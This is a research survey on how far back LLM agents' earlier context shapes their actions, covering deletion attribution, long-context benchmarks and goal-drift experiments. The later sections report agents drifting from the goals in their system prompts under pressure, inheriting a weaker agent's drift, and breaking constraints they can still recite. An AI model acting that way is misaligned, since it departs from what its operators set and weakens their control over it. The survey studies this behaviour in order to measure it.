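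In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) reveal an agent's history one component at a time, in its original order, and record how much each addition raises the log-probability of the action the agent eventually took. In one of their eight constructed cases, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring component was an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had paid for itself.

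Agent runs often contain repeated text. Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, inspected 100 runs of a coding agent and found that after a single edit, the same lines can appear in the file the agent read earlier, in the edit command and in the tool's reply. To test whether an action depends on those lines, researchers have to delete every copy at once.

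*IHDec* deletes all the text from one source, such as the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or the user's messages, and measures the change in the first token of the reply. The tested model was specially trained to prioritise the system prompt. In single-message chats where the model obeyed the system prompt, that prompt generally had more influence than the user's text. In longer chats, it no longer had more influence on average, even when the model obeyed it.

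### Fitting a simple model to many random deletions

*ContextCite* (2024) introduced a method that removes many passages at once. *Tokengeist* (2026), which applies it to agent conversations, uses these settings:

1. Keep each passage with probability one half and hide the rest.
2. Record the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, of the original output given what remains.
3. Repeat for 64 random selections.
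4. Fit a linear model, $b + \sum_i w_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is 1 if passage $i$ was present and 0 if not. The weight $w_i$ is the passage's score.

The fit includes a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, so it can work with fewer deletions than passages if only a few passages matter. To check the result, researchers make new random deletions and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects.

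In the example of the two emails, a linear fit to the probabilities gives each email a weight of 0.45, which is much better than zero. But the method also fails when there are many copies. If ten emails give the same deadline, a random selection has a 1 in 1,024 chance of removing all ten. With 64 selections, there is a 94 percent chance that none removes all ten, in which case the fit would find no effect.

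Each new output also needs its own fit, which takes 64 model calls. Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid this by deleting parts of the context in a set of training examples and learning once, from the results, how to use attention weights to predict a deletion's effect.

### Why attention weights and gradients mislead

Collecting attention weights takes almost no extra computation because the model produces them anyway. However, a weight doesn't show what is in the vector it multiplies. A token with a weight of 0.7 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.07, while a token with a weight of 0.05 and a vector of length 4 contributes 0.2.

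The first token can attend only to itself, so its hidden states depend on nothing else in the text. If every prompt begins with the same start marker, the vector at that position is identical for every prompt, and a head can put 90 percent of its weight there without receiving any information about the particular prompt. The weights have to sum to one, so a head must put them somewhere even when no token is relevant.

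The vector at a later position also carries information relayed from earlier tokens, so attention to a full stop in a deep layer may bring in the content of the whole sentence. Raw attention weights are also hard to compare between texts of different lengths, because a prompt's share of attention tends to shrink as the text gets longer.

Heads differ in how useful they are, too. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show this with a question about a kicker's shortest field goal in a report on an American football game. One head of the model Phi-3.5-mini attended to the three field-goal distances that appeared in the answer, while two others attended mostly to unrelated words. Their method gives each head $h$ in layer $\ell$ a learned coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ and computes

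$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(i)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(i)$ is the head's attention to passage $i$, averaged over the output. These scores performed about as well as methods that make new deletions for every example. Plain averages over heads were accurate for some models and very inaccurate for others.

Gradients measure how much the output would change if a token's vector changed very slightly. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient for every token. But gradients can poorly predict the effect of deleting a passage. Suppose the model gives a word a probability of 0.999, and one passage contributes 8 to the word's log-odds. Removing the passage would reduce the probability to 0.25. The slope of the probability with respect to the log-odds is 0.999 × 0.001 at that point, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.008. Measuring the change in log-odds instead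 of probability fixes the error in this example, but not in cases where two passages interact.

### Deleting steps from an agent's history

For an agent, the output of interest is usually an action, such as running a command, and the agent can word the same action in many ways. In *AGORA*, Zhang and Sun (2026) therefore compare sampled actions. To label a past step, they sample four next actions with the full history and four with that step removed, put the actions into a standard form and pair them up. The label is the share of pairs that differ. They made 21,523 labels from 1,244 runs in simulations of household tasks, school science experiments and a shop.

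Two samples can differ even when deleting the step has no effect. If the agent takes action $a$ with probability $p(a)$ given the full history and $q(a)$ without the step, the expected label is $1-\sum_a p(a)q(a)$. The invented numbers below are for an agent with two possible actions.

| | Chances with the step | Chances without it | Expected label | Corrected label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step has no effect | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 0.50 | 0 |
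| Step has an effect | 90 / 10 | 50 / 50 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

The corrected label subtracts the average disagreement between samples from the same context. This leaves $\tfrac12\sum_a (p(a)-q(a))^2$, which is zero only if the deletion changes nothing. Zhang and Sun did not subtract this average, but their eight samples per step would be enough to estimate it.

They used the labels to train a small model that decides which steps to keep when shortening an agent's history. The average reward was 0.39 with this model, 0.36 with only the last two steps, and 0.42 with the full history. So most of what these agents needed was recent. But every version kept the system prompt and the task instruction, so the comparison doesn't measure how long the agents depended on those. The runs also lasted at most 30 steps.

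Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) deleted much more in *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*. They gave two coding agents 100 software problems and removed between 25 and 100 percent of the agents' earlier reasoning, tool outputs or both. They made some deletions immediately and others after a delay of two turns (a turn is one model call and its results). For each timing, they made 42 comparisons with runs that had no deletions.

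| Deleted from every turn, after two turns | Mini-SWE-agent, problems solved | Trae agent, problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (average of five runs) | 72.6 | 74.6 |
| Reasoning | 74 | 72 |
| Tool outputs | 69 | 70 |
| Both | 59 | 43 |

With the delay, only 5 of the 42 comparisons showed a significant loss, compared with 19 when deletion was immediate. The agents still depended on the older text, but they could retrieve it again. When all tool outputs disappeared after two turns, Trae agent's median run became 73 percent longer, partly because the agent read the same files again. In other configurations, which deleted outputs at random, the agents reread the deleted ones 1.5 to 5 times as often as the ones they still had. Agents could not recover an instruction this way if it existed only in the conversation.

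An agent can also still succeed after its behaviour changes. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, replaced the history with a short record that a program updates at each step. They detected no loss of success (estimated change +1.7 percentage points, 95 percent interval −1.8 to +5.3). They explicitly did not require the agent to take the same actions, since many tasks have several solutions. Final success is therefore a weak test of whether individual decisions depended on the deleted text.

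These deletions measure what later actions require, but a developer may want to know which earlier decision led to a bad outcome. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) repeatedly has the agent make one decision again and continue from there. Early steps nearly always appear to matter, because redoing one of them also redoes every later decision. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a new decision still significantly changes the outcome. The method found the right step in a simulated process with a known answer, but Shah reports no accuracy on real agent failures.

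Having a language model search the record of a failed run for the faulty step takes less computation. *DeFA* (2026) does this with about nine model calls and finds the exact step in 52.7 percent of the runs in one benchmark. For runs of 33 to 130 steps, it finds the exact step only 17.2 percent of the time.

### A distribution of distances

A researcher could use deletion labels to measure how reach varies between actions. For each action, they would delete the earlier steps one at a time, correct the labels for random disagreement and record the distance to the farthest step with a clear effect. Plotting the share of actions whose distance is at least $d$ would give the distribution of reach. For example, the plot might show that 80 percent of actions don't depend on any step more than three steps back, while 5 percent depend on a step at least 50 steps back.

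False positives would distort such a distribution, because a single one can set the measured distance. With 39 earlier steps and a 5 percent error rate per test, an action that depends on none of them would have an 86 percent chance of at least one apparent effect, so each test needs a much stricter threshold. If the researcher plots the average label at each distance instead, there will be little data at long distances. A 30-step run has 29 pairs of steps that are one step apart but only five that are 25 apart.

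Nobody appears to have published a distribution of distances built from deletion labels. Zhang and Sun have suitable data but don't break their labels down by distance. The closest published figures are in *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026), which linked steps in logged agent runs when they used the same file, web resource or database information.

| Collection of runs | Median distance in steps | Links of 10 steps or more |
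|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 2 | 10% |
| SWE-Gym (coding) | 2 | 4% |
| OpenHands (coding) | 4 | 37% |
| AgentRewardBench (web) | 2 | 2% |
| tau2-bench (customer service) | 3.5 | 8% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 14.5 | 76% |

The linking rules explain part of the variation. In the coding and web runs, Zhao linked each access only to the most recent earlier access to the same resource, which favours short distances. In tau-bench, Zhao treated each change to the database as depending on every earlier read, which favours long distances. Zhao notes that two steps can access the same resource without one relying on the other.

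Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues measured similar distances in their runs without deletion. Mini-SWE-agent edited a file a median of one turn after last reading it, and Trae agent a median of four turns after. When the agents reread text, the earlier copy was a median of six turns back for Mini-SWE-agent and 12 for Trae agent. Rereading is ambiguous evidence of how far back an agent's behaviour depends on its context, because it shows that the agent needed old information but also that it didn't simply rely on the copy still in its context.

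### Information represented but not used

An agent's hidden states can contain the information needed for a good decision even when the agent decides badly. Luo, Pan and colleagues showed this in *Represented but Not Used* (2026) with three models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. In one task, an agent crosses a five-by-five grid with obstacles. It sees only the adjacent cells but keeps a record of the cells it has already seen.

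The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates from a hidden state how good each possible move is. They calculated the correct values from the shortest route on the part of the map the agent had discovered. They compared the move the probe rated highest with the move the agent made. In a second task, set in a simulated shop, they used 40 sampled continuations to estimate the value of clicking on each product.

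| Model | Grid: probe right, agent wrong | Grid: agent right, probe wrong | Shop: probe right, agent wrong | Shop: agent right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% | 39.8% | 9.5% |

The probe has an advantage over the agent because it learned from correct answers for 1,200 maps. It might also combine facts that the model stores but never combines. Luo and colleagues therefore edited the hidden states. Shifting them along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects on the agent's choices. A direction learned from how hidden states differ when the values of actions differ worked better. Steering Qwen2.5-7B along it raised the model's success on the grid from 14 to 30 percent.

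These probes read the value of an action, which depends on many earlier observations, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents ignore a single earlier passage. To test that, researchers could give an agent one of two instructions, train a probe to identify which one it received, and check at the same steps whether switching the instruction changes the action. If the probe succeeds at steps where switching the instruction doesn't change the action, the agent retains information about the instruction but isn't using it to choose those actions.

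### The cost of an attribution

The average coding run that Xiao and colleagues collected had 48,400 tokens and 40 steps, which make 780 pairs of an action and an earlier step. Labelling all the pairs with eight samples each takes 6,240 model calls, which process about 200 million tokens in total, compared with about 1 million in the original run. Reusing the samples from the full history for every deletion nearly halves the number of calls. Tracing only the final action takes 312 calls, or 40 if the model's probabilities are available and the researcher scores the recorded action instead of sampling new ones. However, the probability of one exact wording can fall while the agent remains just as likely to take the same action in other words.

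For sampled actions, the number of repeats depends on the size of the effect. Suppose a deletion changes the chance of an action from $p$ to $q$. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level, a researcher needs about

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big]}{(p-q)^2}$$

samples with the passage and as many without it.

| Change in the chance of the action | Samples in each condition |
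|---|---|
| 90% to 50% | 17 |
| 50% to 30% | 90 |
| 50% to 40% | 385 |
| 50% to 45% | 1,560 |

With four samples in each condition, only a complete reversal, from four out of four to none, is statistically significant. Labels like Zhang and Sun's are therefore useful for training a model on thousands of examples, but a single label is weak evidence about a single decision. Testing 39 earlier steps instead of one requires a stricter significance threshold, which roughly doubles the number of samples needed for each step.

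Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely token, doesn't remove the randomness. Shah notes that hosted models still vary because rounding errors depend on which other requests the server is processing at the same time. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues ran their agents at temperature zero, and the five runs of Mini-SWE-agent with nothing deleted still varied between 71 and 76 problems solved out of 100. According to Shah, a local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed can repeat a run exactly. But this measures the effect of a deletion for only one seed, and the effect may differ for another.

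## What long-context test scores say about reach

Developers mostly describe how well a model uses its context by citing its scores on long-context tests, in which a tester puts facts into a long input and asks about them at the end. These scores measure whether the model can find and use distant text when a question directs it there. That is narrower than the distance over which the model uses its context, which is how people often read the scores.

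### Needles and thresholds

The simplest version is the needle-in-a-haystack test. The tester hides one sentence, such as "the magic number for Lisbon is 48213", in a long run of essays and then asks for the number. By 2024 most models passed this test almost perfectly, so Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, built a harder one and used it to give each model an effective context length:

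1. Generate 13 kinds of task at any length required. Some hide several needles or add decoys. Others require the model to follow a chain of variable assignments, find the most frequent words, or answer a question from one paragraph among many.
2. Test each model on 500 examples of each task at 4,000 tokens, then at 8,000, and so on up to 128,000.
3. Average the accuracy over the tasks at each length.
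4. Report the longest length at which the average exceeds 85.6 percent, which is what an older model, Llama 2 7B, scored at 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Claimed window | Score at 4K | Score at 128K | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | 96.7 | 94.4 | over 128K |
| GPT-4 | 128K | 96.6 | 81.2 | 64K |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128K | 95.5 | 77.0 | 32K |
| Qwen2 72B | 128K | 96.9 | 53.7 | 32K |
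| LWM 7B | 1M | 82.3 | 65.0 | under 4K |

Effective length, like any threshold distance, depends on the height of the score curve as well as on how fast it falls. Qwen2 has a far longer effective length than LWM, although it kept only 55 percent of its 4K score at 128K and LWM kept 79 percent. Effective length also depends on the exact threshold. Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.7 at 64K, so a threshold one point lower would have doubled its effective length.

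### Scores at a million tokens

These models are now old, and newer tests use longer contexts. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored 26 models at eight context lengths from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score for lengths up to 128,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best for lengths up to 1 million.

The score for each ability is the average accuracy over a range of input lengths. GPT-5.2 scored 88 on retrieval over the range up to 128,000 tokens and 47 over the range up to 1 million, which implies an average of about 42 between those two lengths. On learning a task from examples in the input, it scored 98 over the whole range. A single effective length for GPT-5.2 would not show this difference between abilities.

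Some of the low scores at extreme lengths may result from how the test was run. Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of any input that exceeded a model's context window, which can delete the evidence the model needs.

The retrieval task in *ATLAS* is a long conversation containing eight near-identical requests, such as eight requests for a poem about tapirs, and the model has to reproduce one particular reply. The software developer Simon Willison reports that on OpenAI's own eight-needle test, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and 96.3 percent between 512,000 and 1 million. At least one model has therefore nearly solved retrieval on request at these lengths.

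Scores on harder tasks still fall as the input gets longer. In GraphWalks, the input is a long list of links between nodes, and the model has to name the nodes reachable from a starting point in a set number of steps. Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at 1 million, according to the website Agentpedia, which cites Anthropic's system card. On an easier GraphWalks task, where the model only has to name a node's immediate parents, it scored 97.5 at 1 million.

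*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) makes the same point with the length held at 128,000 tokens. Models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several baseline tasks, but their scores fell sharply as the researchers made the tasks harder. Effective length therefore depends on both the model and the task.

### What the question contributes

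In all these tests, the question comes at the end of the input and names what the model should find. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the model can retrieve an early rule when asked, but weak evidence that the rule affects its behaviour when no question mentions it, since an agent can recite a rule correctly while breaking it.

The score also applies only if the text is still in the window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement notes that models have usually handled long coding sessions by compaction, summarising the earlier work when the window fills. After compaction, the model's behaviour can depend on the original instruction only through the summary and whatever else the system has kept.

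A low score doesn't show that distant text has no influence. Hsieh and colleagues asked the model Yi-34B to list the most common words in an input of 128,000 tokens. The input began with one worked example, and over 80 percent of the model's output was a string copied from it. The earliest text in the context had largely determined the output, but the output counted as a failure to use long context.

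In other cases, the evidence had stopped influencing the answer. As Hsieh and colleagues added irrelevant paragraphs to a question-answering task, Yi-34B's accuracy approached its score with no paragraphs, and some of its answers matched the ones it gave without them. Accuracy alone can't separate these two kinds of failure, but swapping the evidence for a different fact and checking whether the answer changes would.

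### Length, distance and distraction

Making a test input longer usually also moves the evidence farther from the question and gives the model more irrelevant material to ignore. If the tester places the evidence at random, its average distance from the question rises from 4,000 tokens in an 8,000-token input to 64,000 in a 128,000-token input. Hsieh and colleagues list the lack of control over position as a limitation of their test.

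One remedy is to group test prompts by both context length and distance from evidence to question, as *Where Does Long-Context Supervision Actually Go?* (2026) does. Part of the resulting grid is always empty, because the distance can't exceed the context length.

Distance alone doesn't explain how position affects accuracy. *General Decision Models* (2026) located the supporting sentence in each example of BABILong, a test that scatters simple facts through the text of novels. Three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, were least accurate when that sentence was near the middle. If distance were the only factor, they would have been least accurate when it was at the start.

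Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of length. They split short problems in arithmetic, school mathematics, general knowledge and coding into evidence and a question, and put filler between the two. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems word for word, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2 percent.

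They then weakened the distraction in three ways. They replaced the essays with blank space, they moved the blank space in front of the evidence so the evidence stayed next to the question, and they masked the filler so the model could not attend to it. The table shows the results with 30,000 tokens of filler.

| Filler | Distance from evidence to question | Filler the model can attend to | Loss of accuracy in points |
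|---|---|---|---|
| Blank space between evidence and question | Longer | Blank space | Llama 48 and Mistral 30, each on one task |
| Blank space before the evidence | Unchanged | Blank space | Llama up to 20, Mistral up to 17 |
| Masked filler between evidence and question | Longer | None | Llama up to 50, Mistral up to 34 |

Du and colleagues conclude that length alone hurts performance. The second row supports this best, because distance stays fixed and blank space contains almost nothing to distract a model. But Llama and Mistral encode position only as the distance between tokens, so blank space in front of the evidence can matter only if the model attends to it or because it moves the evidence away from the first token. For such models, length seems to affect performance only through distance and the amount of text that competes for attention.

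The third row tests the effect of distance. Masked filler takes no attention away from the evidence, so the dilution that Xiang describes can't cause the loss. Du and colleagues relate the loss to a bias that models acquire in training, where some distances are more common than others. An empty gap of 30,000 positions is also unlike anything in ordinary text, which could explain some of the loss. On coding problems, masked filler lowered Llama's score by 50 points, while blank space lowered it by only 19.4.

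Larger models were less affected. With blank space between the evidence and the question, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still solved every arithmetic problem at 30,000 tokens. On school mathematics, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini gained 6. All five models that Du and colleagues tested date from 2024 or early 2025, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

Irrelevant text can also hurt a model's predictions when the context is short. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, put short irrelevant sentences in front of simple prompts for five open models. In their example prompt, "The capital of Germany is", adding a sentence about computers that perform mathematical simulations lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 2.3, which cuts its odds against any token with an unchanged logit to about a tenth. Adding "The capital of France is Paris" raises the logit of "Berlin"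 by 1.8. Both sentences add only a few tokens, so the difference comes from their content.

### Two ways to cut the same input

If irrelevant text hurts performance, removing it should help. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, tested this by shortening the same inputs in two ways. One method removes the middle of the input, whatever it contains, while the other identifies the sentences needed for the answer and removes only the rest.

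The clearest contrast comes from Claude Opus 4.7 on the simplest BABILong task, which requires one fact, such as where Mary is now. The inputs were 32,000 tokens long, and both cuts left a quarter of each input.

| Cut | Accuracy, full input | Accuracy, a quarter of the input |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the middle | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Remove only filler | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The two full-input scores differ because Arjmandi ran the model separately for each cut. Each figure is rough, with only 20 questions per cell, but the gap between 6 and 19 correct answers is far larger than chance would produce.

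Removing the middle of an input tests whether the answer depends on the deleted text. It is a poor test of the effect of a shorter input, because it often deletes the needed fact. This cut preserved every fact in only 0.8 percent of all BABILong inputs. Even on inputs with no filler, it lowered Opus 4.7's accuracy on the one-fact task from 1.00 to 0.40.

Deleting text that might matter is the right intervention for measuring reach. If the researcher knows how far back the deleted text was, this is the same intervention that produces a truncation curve. Arjmandi treats such deletion as a flaw, which it is in a study of whether shorter inputs help.

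Removing only filler tests whether irrelevant text does harm. Cutting the input to a quarter of its length this way raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average score on three BABILong tasks from 0.20 to 0.28 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.33 to 0.43. It made no significant difference to the scores of Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The test can't identify which property of the filler did the harm, because removing filler also shortens the input and brings the facts closer to the question.

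On the task that requires two facts, Opus 4.7 scored 0.90 with no filler and 0.40 with 32,000 tokens of input. When three quarters of that input was cut and the facts were kept, it scored 0.35. So filler hurt the model on this task, and about 8,000 tokens were enough to cause most of the drop. This seems to conflict with Arjmandi's explanation of the result for Opus 4.7, which is that the model was already at its ceiling.

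### Word lists and a detective novel

Psychologists study human memory by reading people a list of words and asking them to recall it in any order. After recalling one word, people tend to recall its neighbours in the list next, most often the word that followed it. The chance of recalling a word next falls gradually with its distance in the list from the word just recalled, which psychologists call its lag.

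Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, adapted this to four families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model 500 common words in random order, then repeated the word from the middle of the list and recorded the probability of each list word as the next token. They averaged the results over 5,000 random orders to cancel out the effects of particular words' meanings.

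The probabilities were nearly flat across the list, except that most models showed a peak at the word that had followed the repeated one, and some gave slightly more probability to the most recent words. The models did not show the gradual falloff around the repeated word that is seen in people.

The flat line doesn't show perfect memory at every distance, because a model that ignored the list entirely would also produce one. Every list contained the same 500 words, so such a model would give each word a fixed probability, and its line would be flat after averaging over random orders. The figures are also next-word probabilities rather than recall accuracy, since the prompt contained no instruction to recall anything. The peak is better evidence of influence, because the word that followed the repeated one was about 250 tokens back.

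The peak comes largely from induction heads, which are attention heads that attend from the current token to whatever followed the same token earlier in the text. In the models that had a clear peak, it shrank or nearly vanished when Bajaj and colleagues disabled the strongest induction heads.

A second experiment did test recall. The researchers showed Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B examples of 14-letter lists, each followed by an exact copy, and then gave them a new list. After recalling a letter, the models continued with the next letter in the list with a probability of 0.97 or more. For the base version of Llama, the probability of the next item was 1.00 here and 0.001 in the 500-word experiment. The large difference in list length may account for some of the gap, but much of it probably comes from the examples, which made it clear that the task was to copy.

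In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) tested memory for order over a whole book. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and 70B the full text of Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, about 93,000 tokens, followed by two 50-word passages from it, and asked which came first. They put the same kind of question to 97 people who had finished the novel within the past month.

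People and models were both near chance when the two passages were close together in the book, and more accurate when they were far apart. Both models reached at least 70 percent accuracy for widely separated passages. Distance here is measured between the two passages, not from a passage to the question, so this rise in accuracy doesn't conflict with fading influence.

When Pink and colleagues shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, accuracy stayed about the same, so the models hardly relied on the plot. In each model, they found one attention head that retrieves a signal of how far into the text a passage occurred. Removing that signal lowered accuracy by 10 to 15 percent, to near chance. The information about order is therefore stored with the early tokens, and the model retrieves it when the question quotes the passage.

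### How flat recall fits with fading influence

A simplified attention head shows how a model can retrieve a distant fact reliably even though distant text has little influence on average. Suppose one earlier token matches the current token's query and has an attention score of 12, while the $n$ other tokens score 0. The matching token's weight is $e^{12}/(e^{12}+n)$. If no token matches, each token's weight is about $1/n$.

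| Tokens in the context | Weight on the matching token | Weight on each token if none matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 | 0.62 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14 | 0.000001 |

From 1,000 to 100,000 tokens, the matching token loses about a third of its weight, while the weight of an ordinary token falls a hundredfold. Decoys reduce the match's weight much more. If seven other tokens match equally well, the right one gets a weight of only 0.12, even in a text of 1,000 tokens. The match's position makes no difference in this sketch, but real models also give more weight to certain positions, as the results with masked filler and the weak results in the middle of the context both show.

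A model can pass a recall test at a distance where its influence curve is close to zero, because the test measures only predictions that depend on the distant token, while the curve averages over all predictions. Suppose changing a fact 50,000 tokens back shifts the next-token distribution by a total variation of 0.9 when the model is asked for it, and has no effect anywhere else. If such a question comes up once in 10,000 tokens, the average influence at that distance is 0.00009.

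An instruction at the start of a long task falls between these cases, because the model is never asked about it but some steps resemble it. A command that deletes a backup shares words with the rule "never delete the backups", so the model may attend to the rule at that step. A rule such as "keep costs low" shares few words with the steps it should govern. Earlier work that Du and colleagues cite found that models are worse at retrieving evidence when it shares few words with the question, so an agent is probably more likely to miss such a rule.

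## Measuring how long a goal or instruction governs an agent

An agent has to keep following its goal without being asked about it, whereas a long-context test asks the model directly about a fact in its context. To measure this, researchers give a model an instruction, let it talk or work for a while, and score whether it still complies. A falling score shows that the model has drifted from the instruction, but not why. The instruction may have lost its influence, the agent's own earlier steps may have led it in a different direction, or newer text may conflict with the instruction.

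### Two chatbots in conversation

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts. One copy might have to reply only in French, and the other to respond to everything with joy. After eight rounds, the researchers went back to each point in the conversation, replaced the message there with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and had the chatbot answer again. A short program scored how well each answer followed the system prompt. The test questions never became part of the conversation, so an early test couldn't remind the model of its instruction later.

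Over 200 conversations between two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, the model gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow the other copy's, which it could learn about only from that copy's messages. The researchers then removed the other copy's system prompt and concluded that that prompt did not explain the drift.

Li and colleagues suspected that fading attention to the system prompt caused the drift. In one attention head of a smaller LLaMA2 model, the prompt's share of attention stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between replies. If attention were uniform, the share would decline smoothly as the context grew. They tried raising the share from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, so that with $k = 0.5$ a share of 0.04 becomes 0.2. This made the model follow its prompt more closely but lowered its accuracy on a general-knowledge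 test. For a similar loss of accuracy, repeating the system prompt before the user's messages worked better than raising the share in the later rounds. As with Xiang's attention boost, neither result shows that lost attention caused the drift.

### A simulated fund manager

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested agents that manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt sets one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies the agent holds. Each available stock serves either that goal or the competing goal of profit, but not both. Each step is one quarter, in which the agent sees new prices and uses tools to buy and sell. Over 30 quarters it also receives emails and news articles that favour the competing goal, but never a direct instruction to change.

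The drift score compares a run under pressure with a run that has the same goal and no pressure:

$$GD = \max(0,\; \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{pressure}})$$

Here $\phi$ is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks that serve its goal. If the share is 80 percent without pressure and 60 percent with it, the drift score is 0.2.

When the prompt only stated the goal, the four 2024 models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with profit as the goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 with emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted most from the profit goal, although they were the more capable models. Adding that the goal was the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. The original wording may not have made clear whether the models could weigh other concerns.

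This score measures how far the pressure moved the agent, not how much the goal still influences it. To measure the goal's influence, researchers would have to apply the same pressure to agents with different goals. Arike and colleagues tested both goals, but they always pressured the agent towards the goal it had not been given.

In a harder version, the agent first pursued profit as a temporary goal and then had to notice when to return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned even after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, and its purchases never produced a positive drift score in 240 runs. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. The agents were generally worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

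Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause by altering the temporary phase:

- They replaced it with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower than with the real history in nearly every case, and rose only slightly with length.
- They kept the user's messages but replaced everything the agent had written, along with the tool results, with random strings. Drift rose with the number of such examples.
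- They swapped histories between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history, and Sonnet made some wrong purchases when it continued GPT-4o mini's.

They conclude that agents drift mainly because they repeat patterns in their context, not because the goal is far back. However, most of the supporting correlations and differences were not statistically significant. A repeated token is also easier to ignore than ordinary text. In the test with random strings, an agent that copied its history could not call its tools, so it got the maximum drift score without adopting another goal.

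### Taking over from a weaker agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. They scored the fund's holdings at each step, so an agent could recover from a mistake:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{\text{aligned holdings} - \text{misaligned holdings}}{\text{total budget}}$$

If the agent has invested everything, the score is the fraction of its money in the wrong stocks. Uninvested money counts as half wrong, so an agent that buys nothing scores 0.5.

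Over 30 quarters of pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed essentially no drift. The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had them continue it for ten quarters, with the original goal still in the system prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the correct goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

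A long run without drift is therefore weak evidence that the goal still controls each decision. Qwen3-235B might have kept to its goal partly because its own record contained only good decisions. However, the takeover test used a single GPT-4o-mini run, and the effect varied with the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably after the takeover.

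Some of the inherited drift came from the portfolio rather than the text. After taking over from a GPT-4o-mini run that had included a temporary emissions goal, most models put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental ones they had inherited. Ambiguous wording in the prompt can add to the drift. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when the prompt explicitly said that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to serve the goal.

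Menon and colleagues also tested whether models follow the system prompt when a user message directly contradicts it. Qwen3-235B was among the models that followed it more often, but was also one of the most prone to inherit drift. Following the system prompt in a direct conflict is therefore a poor predictor of resistance to drift.

### Stating a constraint while breaking it

Kruthof (2026) tested whether models that break a constraint can still state it, in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*. Seven models wrote research proposals from 38 briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints, and revised them over six turns. In one condition the user asked for more novelty, a stronger design or an extra component. In a neutral condition the user wrote only "Continue." After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints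 in a separate copy of the conversation, so its answer could not influence the next revision.

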